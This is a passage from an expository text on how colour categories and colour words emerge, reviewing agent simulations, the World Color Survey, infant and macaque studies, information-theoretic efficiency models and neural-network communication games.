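The model so far explains why a population has few colour words, but not why separate populations should have similar ones. In *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009) gave the agents only one human feature, the *just noticeable difference* (JND), which is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can detect. For hue, the JND varies with the wavelength of the light, so people make finer distinctions in some parts of the spectrum than in others. The researchers replaced the model's fixed minimum distance with the human JND, rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1.

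They then ran the game in many isolated populations of 50 agents each and grouped every 50 populations into a "world". In "human" worlds, all agents had the human JND. In "neutral" worlds, the minimum distance everywhere was 0.0143, the average of the human values. Populations of both kinds settled on roughly 10 to 20 colour words.

The comparison with real languages uses the World Color Survey, for which researchers interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small, non-industrial societies between 1976 and 1980. About 24 speakers of each language named 330 Munsell chips, one at a time. Paul Kay and Terry Regier later located the centre of each colour word in the L\*a\*b\* space and measured how widely the languages were dispersed:

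*D* = Σ (over pairs of languages *l*, *l*\*) Σ (over words *c* in *l*) min distance(*c*, *c*\*)

The measure *D* is the sum of the distances from each word *c* in one language to the nearest word *c*\* in another, taken over all words and all pairs of languages. If one language has words centred at 0.2 and 0.7 on a line and another has words centred at 0.3 and 0.6, each of the four words is 0.1 from its nearest counterpart, so *D* is 0.4.

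A value of *D* means little alone, since it grows with the number of languages and words. Kay and Regier therefore compared the real languages with 1,000 artificial sets, made by randomly rotating the real data in colour space. The artificial sets were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as the real languages, and chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. In the simulations, 1,500 neutral worlds were also, on average, about 1.14 times as dispersed as the human worlds.

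### How much the match proves

The agreement is striking for such a simple model, but it is looser than it looks from the matching figures. The two ratios have different baselines, because Kay and Regier rotated real languages in a three-dimensional space, while the neutral worlds contain agents with uniform eyesight and one dimension of colour. Baronchelli and colleagues report that their results stay within 10 per cent of the survey's when they change the population size, the number of stimuli per game or the time of measurement. Staying within 10 per cent isn't a strict test, because a ratio of 1, which would mean that the human JND made no difference, is only 12 per cent below 1.14.

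*D* also compares the simulated languages only with one another. A world could match the ratio perfectly even if all its colour words were centred on the wrong hues, as long as its populations made the same mistakes.

In *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2013) tested whether any uneven JND would fit the survey. They gave agents several artificial JNDs, including some with extra peaks and troughs, a bell-shaped one, and an inverted human JND. Slight variations on the human JND still fitted the survey well, while more jagged ones made populations too similar. The bell-shaped and inverted JNDs did worse than the human one, but not dramatically. The ratio therefore seems to depend more on how uneven the JND is than on which hues the agents distinguish best.

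A later version of the game offers evidence about particular hues. Brent Berlin and Kay had found that languages acquire basic colour words in a fairly fixed order, beginning with black and white, followed by red, green, yellow and blue. The simulation has only hue, so it has no black or white. Its populations agreed soonest where the JND was largest, which produced the order red, violet, green and yellow, blue, orange, and cyan. Baronchelli and colleagues describe this as excellent agreement with Berlin and Kay's order. Most of it fits, but violet comes too early.

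It is also uncertain how closely people's colour categories follow their JNDs. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018) looked for peaks in people's sensitivity at the transitions between pure red, yellow, green and blue, and found them around green and blue, and less clearly around yellow. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports no peak in sensitivity at the boundary between purple and pink, so sensitivity does not seem to explain every boundary between named colours.

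The simulations show that inborn colour categories are not necessary for this kind of regularity. A shared unevenness in eyesight, together with communication, is enough to make languages cluster. Human languages may still have become similar for other reasons, such as a pressure for efficient communication, which could produce the same statistical pattern. Biology also remains part of the explanation, since the JND presumably has its source in the visual system.

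### Weak biases and frozen accidents

Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi call the JND a "weak" bias because it makes some vocabularies more likely without determining which one a population gets. In 600 populations of 200 agents each, the centres of linguistic categories were more common where the JND was small, at least in the middle of the spectrum. Near the ends, the pattern was mainly an effect of the spectrum's boundaries, and it also appeared when the JND was the same across the spectrum.

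They also simulated 5,000 populations with the human JND. Most had between 9 and 19 linguistic categories, and about 1,300 had 14, the most common number. The experimenters averaged the positions of the 14 centres across these 1,300 populations to find a typical vocabulary, then measured each population's distance from it. Most were fairly close, but a few were very far away. Such extreme cases were more frequent than among sets of 14 randomly placed centres, after adjusting for the difference in average distance.

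Baronchelli and colleagues attribute the extreme cases to "frozen accidents". Once a population happens to agree on a word, that agreement affects all its later games, and the JND may be too weak to undo it. A single language could therefore depart widely from the usual pattern without being evidence against a shared bias, which is visible only across many languages. They did not look for such cases among real languages because the survey includes too few languages with the same number of colour words.

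### Infants before colour words

Agents in the Category Game begin with no category boundaries, but infants may begin with some. Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, tested infants aged four to six months with hues from the chart used in the World Color Survey. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like* describes the method, which resembled the cricket experiment. The infants saw one hue repeatedly, and the experimenters measured whether they looked longer at a new one. Separate groups saw 13 different pairs of hues. The infants looked longer at the new hue in some pairs but not in others, and this pattern divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

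These divisions matched distinctions common in the survey's languages. The boundaries also fell near the axes along which the early visual system compares signals from the eye's three types of colour receptor, or cones. In *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, Xiao, Kavanau and colleagues (2011) found a similar link for the boundary between "warm" and "cool" colours, which colour words in many languages tend not to cross. Whether a colour is warm or cool correlates with whether it excites one type of cone more than another.

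Brain measurements support the behavioural result for one boundary. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) showed infants aged five to seven months a colour that alternated either between green and blue or between two shades of green. Both pairs differed by the same amount in L\*a\*b\* space. Areas towards the back and sides of the brain responded more when the colour alternated between green and blue.

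Skelton told Scientific American that the results suggest "we're all working from the same template". On this view, culture affects which of the available distinctions a language uses. Infants learning Vietnamese probably distinguish green from blue even if the language has no separate words for them. The infant studies make it unlikely that children start with a blank interval, as agents in the Category Game do. They don't refute the model, though, because it shows only what would be sufficient for shared colour categories to form.

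### Macaques without colour words

Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, object that infants of several months have already had considerable exposure to culture. This objection does not explain why the infants' boundaries fall near the cone axes. The researchers studied macaques, which have almost the same colour vision as people but no language. If vision alone produced shared colour categories, macaques should have them.

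Four macaques completed 209,456 trials. In each, a macaque saw a coloured disc, waited a moment, and then had to look at the disc of exactly the same colour among four. The experimenters used 64 hues and rewarded only exact matches, so they never taught the animals any categories. They studied the errors because an animal that has a colour category should err towards its centre, much as someone who remembers a shade as "orange" might later choose a more typical orange than the one they saw.

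Garside and colleagues conclude that the macaques had no shared colour categories, although at first the animals seemed to share two, one centred on peach and the other on teal. Errors can also be biased towards a colour if the space used to select the hues is uneven, so that some neighbouring hues look more alike than others. A category should make an animal mistake the hue farther from the centre for the nearer one more often than the reverse, whereas an uneven space should make both mistakes equally common. The macaques' pooled errors fitted the uneven space better.

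One macaque did have a category of its own, centred on pea green. This suggests that the method can detect categories and that an animal can form one without language. However, this macaque had a small blind area caused by damage to its visual cortex, and the experimenters had to arrange its discs differently, so it was not ideal for checking the method.

When the researchers applied the same analysis to data from English speakers, they found signs of both an uneven space and real categories. The analysis suggested four or five categories, fewer than the eight or so that English names among such colours. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, note that these categories also did not match those of the World Color Survey. In their own experiment, 20 people struck coloured cubes with whichever of two coloured sabers matched better. When the experimenters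 changed the range of hues, the border between the two colours moved part of the way with it. They conclude that colour words have a limited role in fast matching tasks. If so, such tasks may be a poor measure of the categories people use when they talk.

With that reservation, the macaque results fit the Category Game well. The animals did not have similar categories despite having similar eyes, and in the model, too, a shared bias in eyesight leads to a shared vocabulary only through communication. But people and macaques differ in more than language, so the comparison can't show that language is the cause.

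The infant and macaque results are also easier to reconcile than they first appear. Macaques and people both tended to err away from the hues at either end of one of the cone axes. Infants might be responding to this kind of unevenness, which does not by itself amount to a set of categories. In *Color categorization in infants*, Maule and Franklin (2019) similarly describe the infants' boundaries as discontinuities around which adults' colour words may form.

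### A game in which every hue is worth the same

As in the guessing game, no stimulus in the Category Game is worth more than another. Puglisi and colleagues designed the model for cases in which nothing in the world requires a boundary at one point instead of another. They mention cups and glasses, which shade into each other. Contreras Kallens and colleagues object that most categories instead reflect what people do to things and what things might do to people. In their view, Cangelosi and Parisi's foragers, though simple, capture this better than most later models. The match with the World Color Survey is therefore evidence about how names come to be shared, not about whether payoffs can determine category boundaries.

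Two recent macaque experiments do give colours unequal value. In *State-space modeling reveals separable cognitive color and shape representations in macaques*, Loggia and Conway (2026) had four animals choose among objects on a touchscreen for four years. Each of the 1,296 objects had a reward that depended on its colour and shape. A model in which the animals formed categories predicted their choices better than one in which they memorised the value of each object. Because the rewards varied smoothly, the experiment does not show whether a sharp change in payoff would fix a category boundary.

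Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026), in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, tested whether categories formed for a purpose persist when the purpose is absent. Over nine years, two macaques learned which colours went with which shapes in a set of 12 objects. They then did a matching task like Garside's, without those objects. Their errors leaned towards four to six colours, compared with two for macaques without the training, and the exact colours differed between the two animals. This would be expected if colours that matter to an animal become categories without any communication. However, the researchers also tried to separate real categories from unevenness in the colour space, as Garside and colleagues had done, and the results were inconclusive.

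## Why a few broad colour words can be efficient

In the Category Game, vocabularies stay small because words merge more and more slowly. Another explanation is that a listener can already learn most of what a speaker knows about a colour from a few broad words, so further words add little. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a formula and tested it on the World Color Survey and English. The formula resembles the soaking example, in which each category had a made-up penalty, but it measures both the penalty and the benefit of words in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

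### Complexity and accuracy

A speaker has a colour in mind and says one word to a listener. The model describes this with three variables:

- *U* is the colour itself.
- *M* is what the speaker wants to convey about it. Zaslavsky and colleagues call this a "meaning", but in a technical sense. It is a probability distribution over colours, because the speaker is slightly unsure which colour it is.
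- *W* is the word.

The *complexity* of a naming system, *I*(*M*;*W*), is the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's meaning:

*I*(*M*;*W*) = Σ *p*(*m*) *q*(*w*|*m*) log₂[*q*(*w*|*m*)/*q*(*w*)]

Here *p*(*m*) is how often speakers need to convey the meaning *m*, *q*(*w*|*m*) is the probability that they use the word *w* for it, and *q*(*w*) is how often they use *w* overall. The *accuracy* of the system, *I*(*W*;*U*), is the number of bits the word carries about the colour. The best system minimises

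*I*(*M*;*W*) − β*I*(*W*;*U*)

where β is the number of bits of complexity that one bit of accuracy is worth.

Suppose there are only four colours, and people talk about them equally often. A speaker who means red gives red a probability of 3/4 and orange 1/4, and a speaker who means orange does the reverse. Green and blue form a second pair of the same kind. With one word for everything, complexity and accuracy are both zero. With one word for red and orange and another for green and blue, the word carries one bit about the speaker's meaning (complexity) and one bit about the colour (accuracy), because it reduces four possibilities to two. With four words, complexity doubles to two bits, but accuracy rises only to 1.19 bits, because the speaker is still uncertain about the colour.

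| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy | Score at β = 1.03 | Score at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words: red/orange and green/blue | 1 | 1 | **−0.03** | −5.00 |
| Two words: red/green and orange/blue | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.13 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | 0.78 | **−5.13** |

Lower scores are better. Grouping red with green adds as much complexity as grouping red with orange but conveys less than a fifth as much information about the colour, so systems that group similar colours score better. When β is below 1, a single word is best, because each bit of accuracy requires at least one bit of complexity. The speaker knows the colour only through *M*, so a word cannot carry more information about the colour than about the speaker's meaning. The four-word system scores better than the best two-word system only when β exceeds about 5.3.

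Using four words loosely can work better than using either two or four words strictly. At β = 5, the two-word system scores −4.00 and the four-word system −3.94. If speakers with four words call a red thing "red" only 70 per cent of the time and "orange" otherwise, do the reverse with orange things, and treat green and blue in the same way, they score −4.03. Their words still give the listener a hint about the exact colour, with much less complexity than strict use of all four. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore predict that efficient languages will have blurred boundaries between colour words and some colours with no agreed name, and real languages have both.

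### How close languages come

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the model to real languages by representing each meaning as a bell-shaped distribution around one of the survey's chips in L\*a\*b\* space. For *q*(*w*|*m*), they used the share of a language's speakers who gave the name *w* to the chip at the centre of *m*. They then found the value of β at which each language came closest to the best possible system.

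On average, the languages fell only 0.18 bits short of the optimum, at values of β around 1.03. Accuracy therefore seems to matter only slightly more than simplicity. An earlier measure of efficiency, which counted words instead of bits, gave an average shortfall of 0.70.

Choosing β separately for each language makes a close fit easier, and perhaps most sensible vocabularies would score well. Zaslavsky and colleagues checked this by shifting each language's categories around the hue circle in 39 steps. Each variant kept the same number of words and the same category shapes on the colour chart. In 93 per cent of languages, the real system had a better trade-off than all 39 variants, and in the rest it beat most of them. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* re-implements the model and again finds languages close to the limit, towards its simpler end.

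As β rises gradually from 1, the best system gains categories one after another, in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay described. The main exception is yellow, which comes first in the model, before black, white and red. The survey's simplest languages have words for black, white and red, but no dominant word for yellow.

Near-optimal systems could arise in several ways. People might adjust their words because of misunderstandings, or children might fail to learn systems that are too complex. The formula describes the resulting system but doesn't specify how it arose. It also doesn't require anyone to gain or lose anything by using a word, which leaves open what role goals play.

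### Where goals enter

Goals enter mainly through *p*(*m*), the *communicative need* for each colour, or how often people need to talk about it. In the four-colour example, suppose red and orange each come up 40 per cent of the time, and green and blue 10 per cent each. If the language can have only three words, splitting the red/orange category adds 0.15 bits of accuracy, while splitting the green/blue one adds only 0.04. People who often talk about ripe fruit would therefore have reason to make finer distinctions among reds than among blues.

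Need measures only how often people have to mention a colour, though, while a payoff also depends on what is at stake. If a deadly mushroom is rare, people seldom have to mention its colour, so that colour counts for little in the formula. The penalty for a misunderstanding also depends only on how far the listener's beliefs differ from the speaker's, so confusing two shades of orange is penalised equally whether or not one of them belongs to something poisonous. Zaslavsky and colleagues point out that their method is a special case of rate-distortion theory, which allows any measure of how bad an error is. The theory could therefore include the harm of a lost meal or a poisoning, but the version that fits the survey so well does not.

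A goal could also change what the word has to convey. In *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, the goal is to identify objects in photographs, such as apples and bananas, from their average colour alone. The best colour classes preserve the most information about the kind of object, and the method has some success in finding them. If *U* recorded only whether a mushroom was edible, and every hue below 0.6 was safe, two words with a boundary at 0.6 would convey everything, however many hues people could see. In the model of colour naming, though, *U* is the colour itself, so only need can make the model's categories goal-relevant.

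### Objects, fruit and the colours people talk about

Some of the evidence about need comes from *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (Gibson, Futrell and colleagues, 2017), which measured how well people could communicate each of 80 colours. The measure is how many bits of uncertainty a listener would still have, after hearing a word, about which colour chip the speaker meant. Fewer bits mean better communication. With no word, the uncertainty is about 6.3 bits. English words reduce it to an average of 3.80, Bolivian Spanish words to 3.86, and those of the Tsimane', who farm, hunt and forage in lowland Bolivia, to 4.88. In these three languages and in every language of the survey, people communicated warm colours better than cool ones.

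To find out why, Gibson and colleagues analysed 20,000 photographs in which observers had marked the main object. Objects were more often red, orange or yellow, and backgrounds were more often green or blue. The more likely a colour was to belong to an object rather than a background, the better people communicated it, with correlations of about 0.44 to 0.57 in the three languages. Gibson and colleagues infer that people need words for warm colours because they talk about objects. In *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the shape of colour space.

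In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) tried to infer how often speakers need to refer to each colour, separately for each of 130 languages. They started from the colour chips that speakers had chosen as the best example of each word, such as the reddest red. If a language is efficient, each best example should lie at the average of the colours the word covers, weighted by how often speakers need to refer to them. They assumed this was true and worked backwards to find the most even distribution of needs across colours that was consistent with the examples.

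The estimated average need for some colours, such as bright yellows and reds, was 36 times as high as for others, such as bluish-green pastels and browns. Twomey and colleagues then used the needs to predict which word people would use for each chip, and compared the predictions with the words the survey had recorded in a separate task. In 84 per cent of the 110 languages they tested, these predictions were better than ones that assumed equal need. Needs also varied between languages, and were slightly more similar where people lived close together or in the same kind of environment. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference.

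The comparison closest to the mushroom example concerns fruit eaten by monkeys and apes in the Kibale rainforest in Uganda. Inferred need was low for the colours of unripe fruit, medium for those of half-ripe fruit and high for those of ripe fruit. One would expect this pattern if people, or their ancestors, had formed colour categories to eat well.

The pattern doesn't establish that explanation, and Twomey and colleagues warn that it doesn't imply that naming fruit determined the needs. They inferred the needs from colour vocabularies and did not count how often people talked about each colour. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the causation may also run the other way. Fruit may have evolved warm colours because primates notice them, much as other fruit signals its ripeness to birds. In that case, primate vision could explain both why the fruit has those colours and why they are easy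 to name, even if nobody's survival depended on a colour word.

The Tsimane' complicate any simple link between colour words and survival. They depend on natural foods more than students in Boston do, yet their colour words are less informative. Gibson and colleagues showed people pairs of objects that differed only in colour, one object at a time, and asked what each was. One pair was a ripe and an unripe banana, a difference that matters for eating. Tsimane' speakers used colour words much less often than English speakers, and more often for manufactured things such as cups and combs than for fruit and vegetables. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the Tsimane' may not need colour words for plants because they have a large plant vocabulary. If so, a language can have words for a distinction that matters for survival without any effect on its colour words.

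### Networks that learn efficient words

Simulated agents can develop efficient colour vocabularies without being given a formula for efficiency. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) found that very simple learning from reward produced near-optimal divisions of colour space. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' trade-offs between accuracy and complexity were very similar to those of human languages.

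Chaabouni and colleagues traced this efficiency to the use of discrete signals. A word is one item from a list, so it can't vary smoothly with the colour, which limits how much it can convey. They conclude that efficient colour categories are a general property of communication with discrete signals and don't require specifically human biology. Their result also weakens the case for explaining the human categories by survival, since networks with no survival needs reach similar trade-offs.

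Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, added successive generations, each learning its words from the one before, and combined this repeated learning with communication in their explanation. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker and colleagues (2025) added an explicit term for utility, the reward agents earn in their task. In the paper's colour game, a speaker sees a colour blurred by random noise and sends a signal to a listener.

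Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, criticise the wider tradition to which such games belong for treating meaning as a mapping from signals to things, and communication as description. They argue that people also use words to influence what others do. A colour game is a clear example of what they criticise, because it ends once the listener has identified the colour, and neither agent uses the colour for anything.

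### Broad words and narrow words in context

The efficiency formula treats colours one at a time, but people usually name a colour when others are present. "Green" is enough to pick out a green chip next to a grey and a blue one, but a speaker might need "sage" to pick out one of three greens. A language with only broad words would not let the speaker distinguish the three greens, and one with only narrow words would require needless effort when "green" is enough.

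*NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) studied this with pairs of neural networks that started with English words instead of inventing their own. The speaker named one of three colour chips with a single word, and the listener had to pick that chip. The networks first learned from records drawn from 15,434 successful rounds of the same game between people. They then played with each other, and both learned from a reward based on how confidently the listener chose the right chip. In some versions, the speaker could not see the other two chips.

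Zhang and colleagues measured how informative a word is by how close together the chips it names lie in L\*a\*b\* space, so "sage" scores higher than "green". Speakers that saw all three chips in both stages of training used an average of 34.5 words, with an average informativeness of 2.60, compared with 49 words and 2.78 for people. Speakers that never saw the other chips used only 21.1 words, and these were much narrower, at 5.28, but the speakers communicated less successfully.

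The speakers that saw the other chips chose narrower words when those chips were more similar to the target, as people do, but the effect was only about a quarter as strong. It was already present after the networks had learned from the human records, so the reward was not necessary for it. The games mainly enlarged the vocabulary, which was 12.7 words before them.

In a second experiment, the networks again learned from human records, but then played games of different difficulty. One group always saw clearly different colours, another always saw similar ones, and a third saw both equally often. The first group used "pink" for a much wider range of colours than the second. The second group also adapted its words most to the context. But contrary to what Zhang and colleagues had expected, the three groups ended with about the same number of words and the same average informativeness, so context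 had no clear effect on how coarse the whole vocabulary was.

The games also moved the words' meanings further from English. For each word, Zhang and colleagues averaged the colours it named and measured the distance from the human average. In the first experiment, the mean distance rose from about 20 units to 47, nearly half the distance between black and white. One speaker called a chip "olive" before the games and "purple" afterwards.

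### More listeners, more compact categories

The colours that agents called by one word also became scattered. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) tested two possible remedies. They had the speaker play with 5 or 30 listeners in turn, in case the scattered categories were conventions that only two partners shared. They also repeated examples of rare words during the first stage of training until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples, in case agents had learned those words badly.

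They measured convexity by drawing the smallest convex region around all the colours with a given name and calculating the fraction of that region those colours fill. A score of 1 means the colours fill the whole region. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Different words | Informativeness | Convexity | Distance from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human records only | 13.6 | 3.18 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
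| Then games with 1 listener | 31.8 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Then games with 30 listeners | 21.7 | 2.38 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| 30 listeners, rare words repeated to 100 | 29.7 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| 1 listener, rare words repeated to 200 | 42.6 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| People | 49.0 | 2.78 | 0.32 | – |

Playing for reward raised the success rate from 87 to 94 per cent but reduced convexity from 0.60 to 0.24. In Jäger's signalling games, payoffs lead to convex categories because a close guess earns almost as much as an exact one. Here the listener only has to pick the right chip out of three, so a word can cover some greens and some pinks and still be useful, as long as the two rarely appear together.

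Using more listeners made the categories more compact, as one would expect if the scattered ones were private conventions, but it did not bring the words closer to English. Without extra examples of rare words, the words were furthest from English with 30 listeners, even though every listener had learned from the English records.

Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners and moderate repetition of rare words the most human-like combination overall. That judgement depends on how much weight convexity gets, since a single listener with more repetition came much closer to people in vocabulary size and informativeness. The human convexity score of 0.32 is low for categories that many theorists regard as convex. This may be partly because the records pool many players, so a few stray uses of "green" can greatly enlarge the region the word covers.

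### From words back to perception

In these studies, agents changed their words while the colour space stayed fixed. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) let communication change how agents see. The images showed 64 kinds of object, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. A sender described an object in three symbols, and a receiver had to pick another image of the same kind of object from a set of three.

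Each agent had a visual network already trained to classify the objects. Ohmer and colleagues gave some of these networks a bias, so that objects of the same shape, for example, produced similar activity. When they kept the networks fixed, agents' messages mostly described the features their networks were biased towards. When they let the networks change during the game, learning a language also changed how the networks represented objects. A network without an added bias initially distinguished colours much better than sizes or shapes. After its agent had learned a language mainly about shape, it distinguished shapes better and relied less on colour. Partners' internal representations also usually became more alike.

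Ohmer and colleagues measured the visual network's response to images alone, whereas the figures for Cangelosi and Harnad's thieves reflected calls. The change in Ohmer and colleagues' agents was therefore in how they processed what they saw. These agents also kept practising object classification throughout, so the game could not simply erase distinctions it didn't use.

The games generally led agents to represent colour, size and shape together more accurately, especially when both partners could adapt. These features defined the 64 objects, and an agent earned the same reward for identifying any object. The experiment therefore shows that agents' perception can adapt to what they need to communicate, but the designers chose those needs in advance.

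## Coordination without shared meaning

In Zhang and colleagues' colour games, playing for reward made hearers pick the right chip more often and moved the agents' words away from English. The higher success rate alone does not show that speakers and hearers meant the same thing. The third step of the four-step proposal requires a population to share names for its categories, and most of the studies so far have relied on communicative success as evidence that it does.

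### Rabbits and bright yellow things

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" on other occasions. The local says yes when there is a rabbit and no when there is an owl. But the same answers would also fit "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit", since these are present whenever a rabbit is.

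Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is right, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Further questions would not settle the matter, because the translator can reinterpret other words to fit the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* describes the general method, which is to change what the names stand for and then change the predicates to match, so that the two changes cancel out. Quine did not conclude that communication fails, because he judged it by how smoothly people interact. By that standard, agents that always succeed are communicating, whatever goes on inside them.

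Steels and Belpaeme compare Quine's "gavagai" to a word that means "bright" to some of their agents and "yellow" to others. The difference stays hidden until the agents meet a bright blue object. Unlike in Quine's case, there is a fact to discover about what the word means to each agent, because the program stores each agent's category.

Suppose that one context in a hundred contains an object that separates the two meanings. The agents could succeed in 99 per cent of their games without agreeing on what the word means. The chance of meeting no such context in 300 games is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A run of 300 successes is therefore fair evidence that two agents disagree in fewer than one in a hundred of the contexts they meet. It is not evidence about contexts they never meet, so the two meanings could coexist forever in a wood without bright blue things.

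### A light and a switch

In the guessing game, both agents see the objects, and the speaker points to the topic after a failure. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) removed this common ground. Their sender sees the state of the world but not the receiver's action, and the receiver hears a signal and acts without seeing the state. The two share only the signal and the reward. The researchers intend this as an extreme case of communication between partners that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

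In the simplest version, a light is red or green and the receiver can open or close a switch. One of two reward tables applies, and the agents do not know which.

| Light | Table A: open | Table A: close | Table B: open | Table B: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Green | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Agents take turns as sender and receiver. As a sender, an agent adds up the rewards for each pairing of a light and a word. As a receiver, it adds up the rewards for each pairing of a word and an action, and the program does not connect the two records.

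Suppose that Table B applies and that two agents, Ann and Bob, have developed opposite habits. Ann says "ba" for red and "bo" for green. She opens the switch when she hears "ba" and closes it when she hears "bo". Bob does the reverse, both as speaker and as hearer.

| Speaker | Light | Word | What the hearer does | What the speaker would have done | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Red | ba | Closes | Open | +1 |
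| Ann | Green | bo | Opens | Close | +1 |
| Bob | Red | bo | Closes | Open | +1 |
| Bob | Green | ba | Opens | Close | +1 |

Every game succeeds, even though the hearer never responds to a word as the speaker would. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding.

Now suppose that Table A applies and that Bob has the same habits as Ann. Every game succeeds again, and Ann's experience is the same as before. She earns +1 for saying "ba" when the light is red and for opening the switch when she hears "ba". The change of table and the change in Bob's habits cancel out, as in Quine's recipe, so Ann can't tell from her successes which table applies. If she assumed that Bob used the words as she does, she would conclude that a red light calls for opening the switch, which is right under Table A and wrong under Table B.

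### New partners

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times. The agents played 10,000 episodes with one set of partners and then another 10,000 that included new partners. The researchers measured the average reward and how often the receiver met the sender's "intent" by doing what the sender would have done on hearing the signal. "Intent" is a generous term, since the sender can't know which action the light calls for. A successful misunderstanding is an episode that earns a positive reward without meeting this intent.

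| Agents in the first phase | Reward | Intent met | Successful misunderstandings | Change in the second phase | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | 51% | A newcomer joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | 2% | A newcomer joins | 0.99 |
| Three, with one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | 50% | That pair also interacts | 0.71 |

Pairs of agents learned to coordinate perfectly, but they were only about as likely as not to understand the signals in the same way. In about 40 per cent of runs, the sender's intent was almost always met, and in another 40 per cent it almost never was. Only pairs that shared an interpretation could absorb a newcomer. In a pair that did not, a newcomer would hear "ba" from Ann when the light was red and from Bob when it was green, so no single response to "ba" would suit both.

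Three agents avoid the problem if they all interact with each other. To see why, suppose Cat joins Ann and Bob from the start, and every pair succeeds in both directions. When Ann says "ba" for red, Bob and Cat must both do what a red light calls for, so they respond to "ba" in the same way. When Bob speaks, the same reasoning applies to Ann and Cat. All three therefore respond alike. The argument works for any number of states and actions, and Kondylidis and colleagues found the same pattern with three of each. Agents in the 2025 foraging games also came to share a code when three trained together instead of two.

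The argument fails if Ann and Bob talk only to Cat. They still have to respond alike to Cat's words, but Cat may respond differently from both of them. If so, every game between Ann and Bob will fail when they meet. With a third of the pairs always failing, the average reward would be 1/3. If this happened in half of the runs and the rest went perfectly, the overall average would be 0.67. The observed average was 0.71 after 10,000 further episodes, so the agents had repaired very little. Four agents in two groups, who at first talked only to the other group, ended with 0.68. Adding agents therefore does not help unless the right ones talk to each other.

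The way the agents learn may partly explain why they fail to recover. They stop trying random signals and actions after the first 5,000 episodes, and each word they keep using retains the total of its past rewards, so thousands of old successes can outweigh new failures. Agents that gave more weight to recent games might do better. The proof also assumes that an agent responds to a word in the same way no matter who says it. An agent that learned a separate code for each partner could succeed with all of them without any common interpretation.

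### Matching photographs without recognising them

Agents that see the same things can also succeed without sharing the expected meanings. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated a game in which two neural networks communicate about photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender sees two photographs of different kinds, one of them the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the same two photographs in random order and must pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds, which should encourage the networks to use symbols for kinds.

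Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each network's internal patterns were for every pair of photographs. They compared these similarities between the two networks, and with those in the input, which came from a vision network trained to recognise objects. Learning to communicate made the two networks' similarities more like each other and less like those in the input. In successful runs of the easier game, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but each network's correlation with the input was only 0.33. In the few runs where communication failed, the networks stayed closer to the input and were much less like each other.

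Categorical perception does not seem to explain this, because photographs of the same kind of thing became less alike to the agents. If agents that only had to tell beavers from bayonets had stopped noticing differences among beavers, photographs of beavers would have become more alike. In the sender, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and of a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

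Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Networks trained on the easier game still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and those trained on the harder game 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the experimenters swapped the target and the other input, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. The networks seemed to compare low-level properties of the two inputs, so that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this" instead of naming a kind of thing. Harnad's objection that the guessing game requires only relative judgements therefore applies to the sender as well as the receiver.

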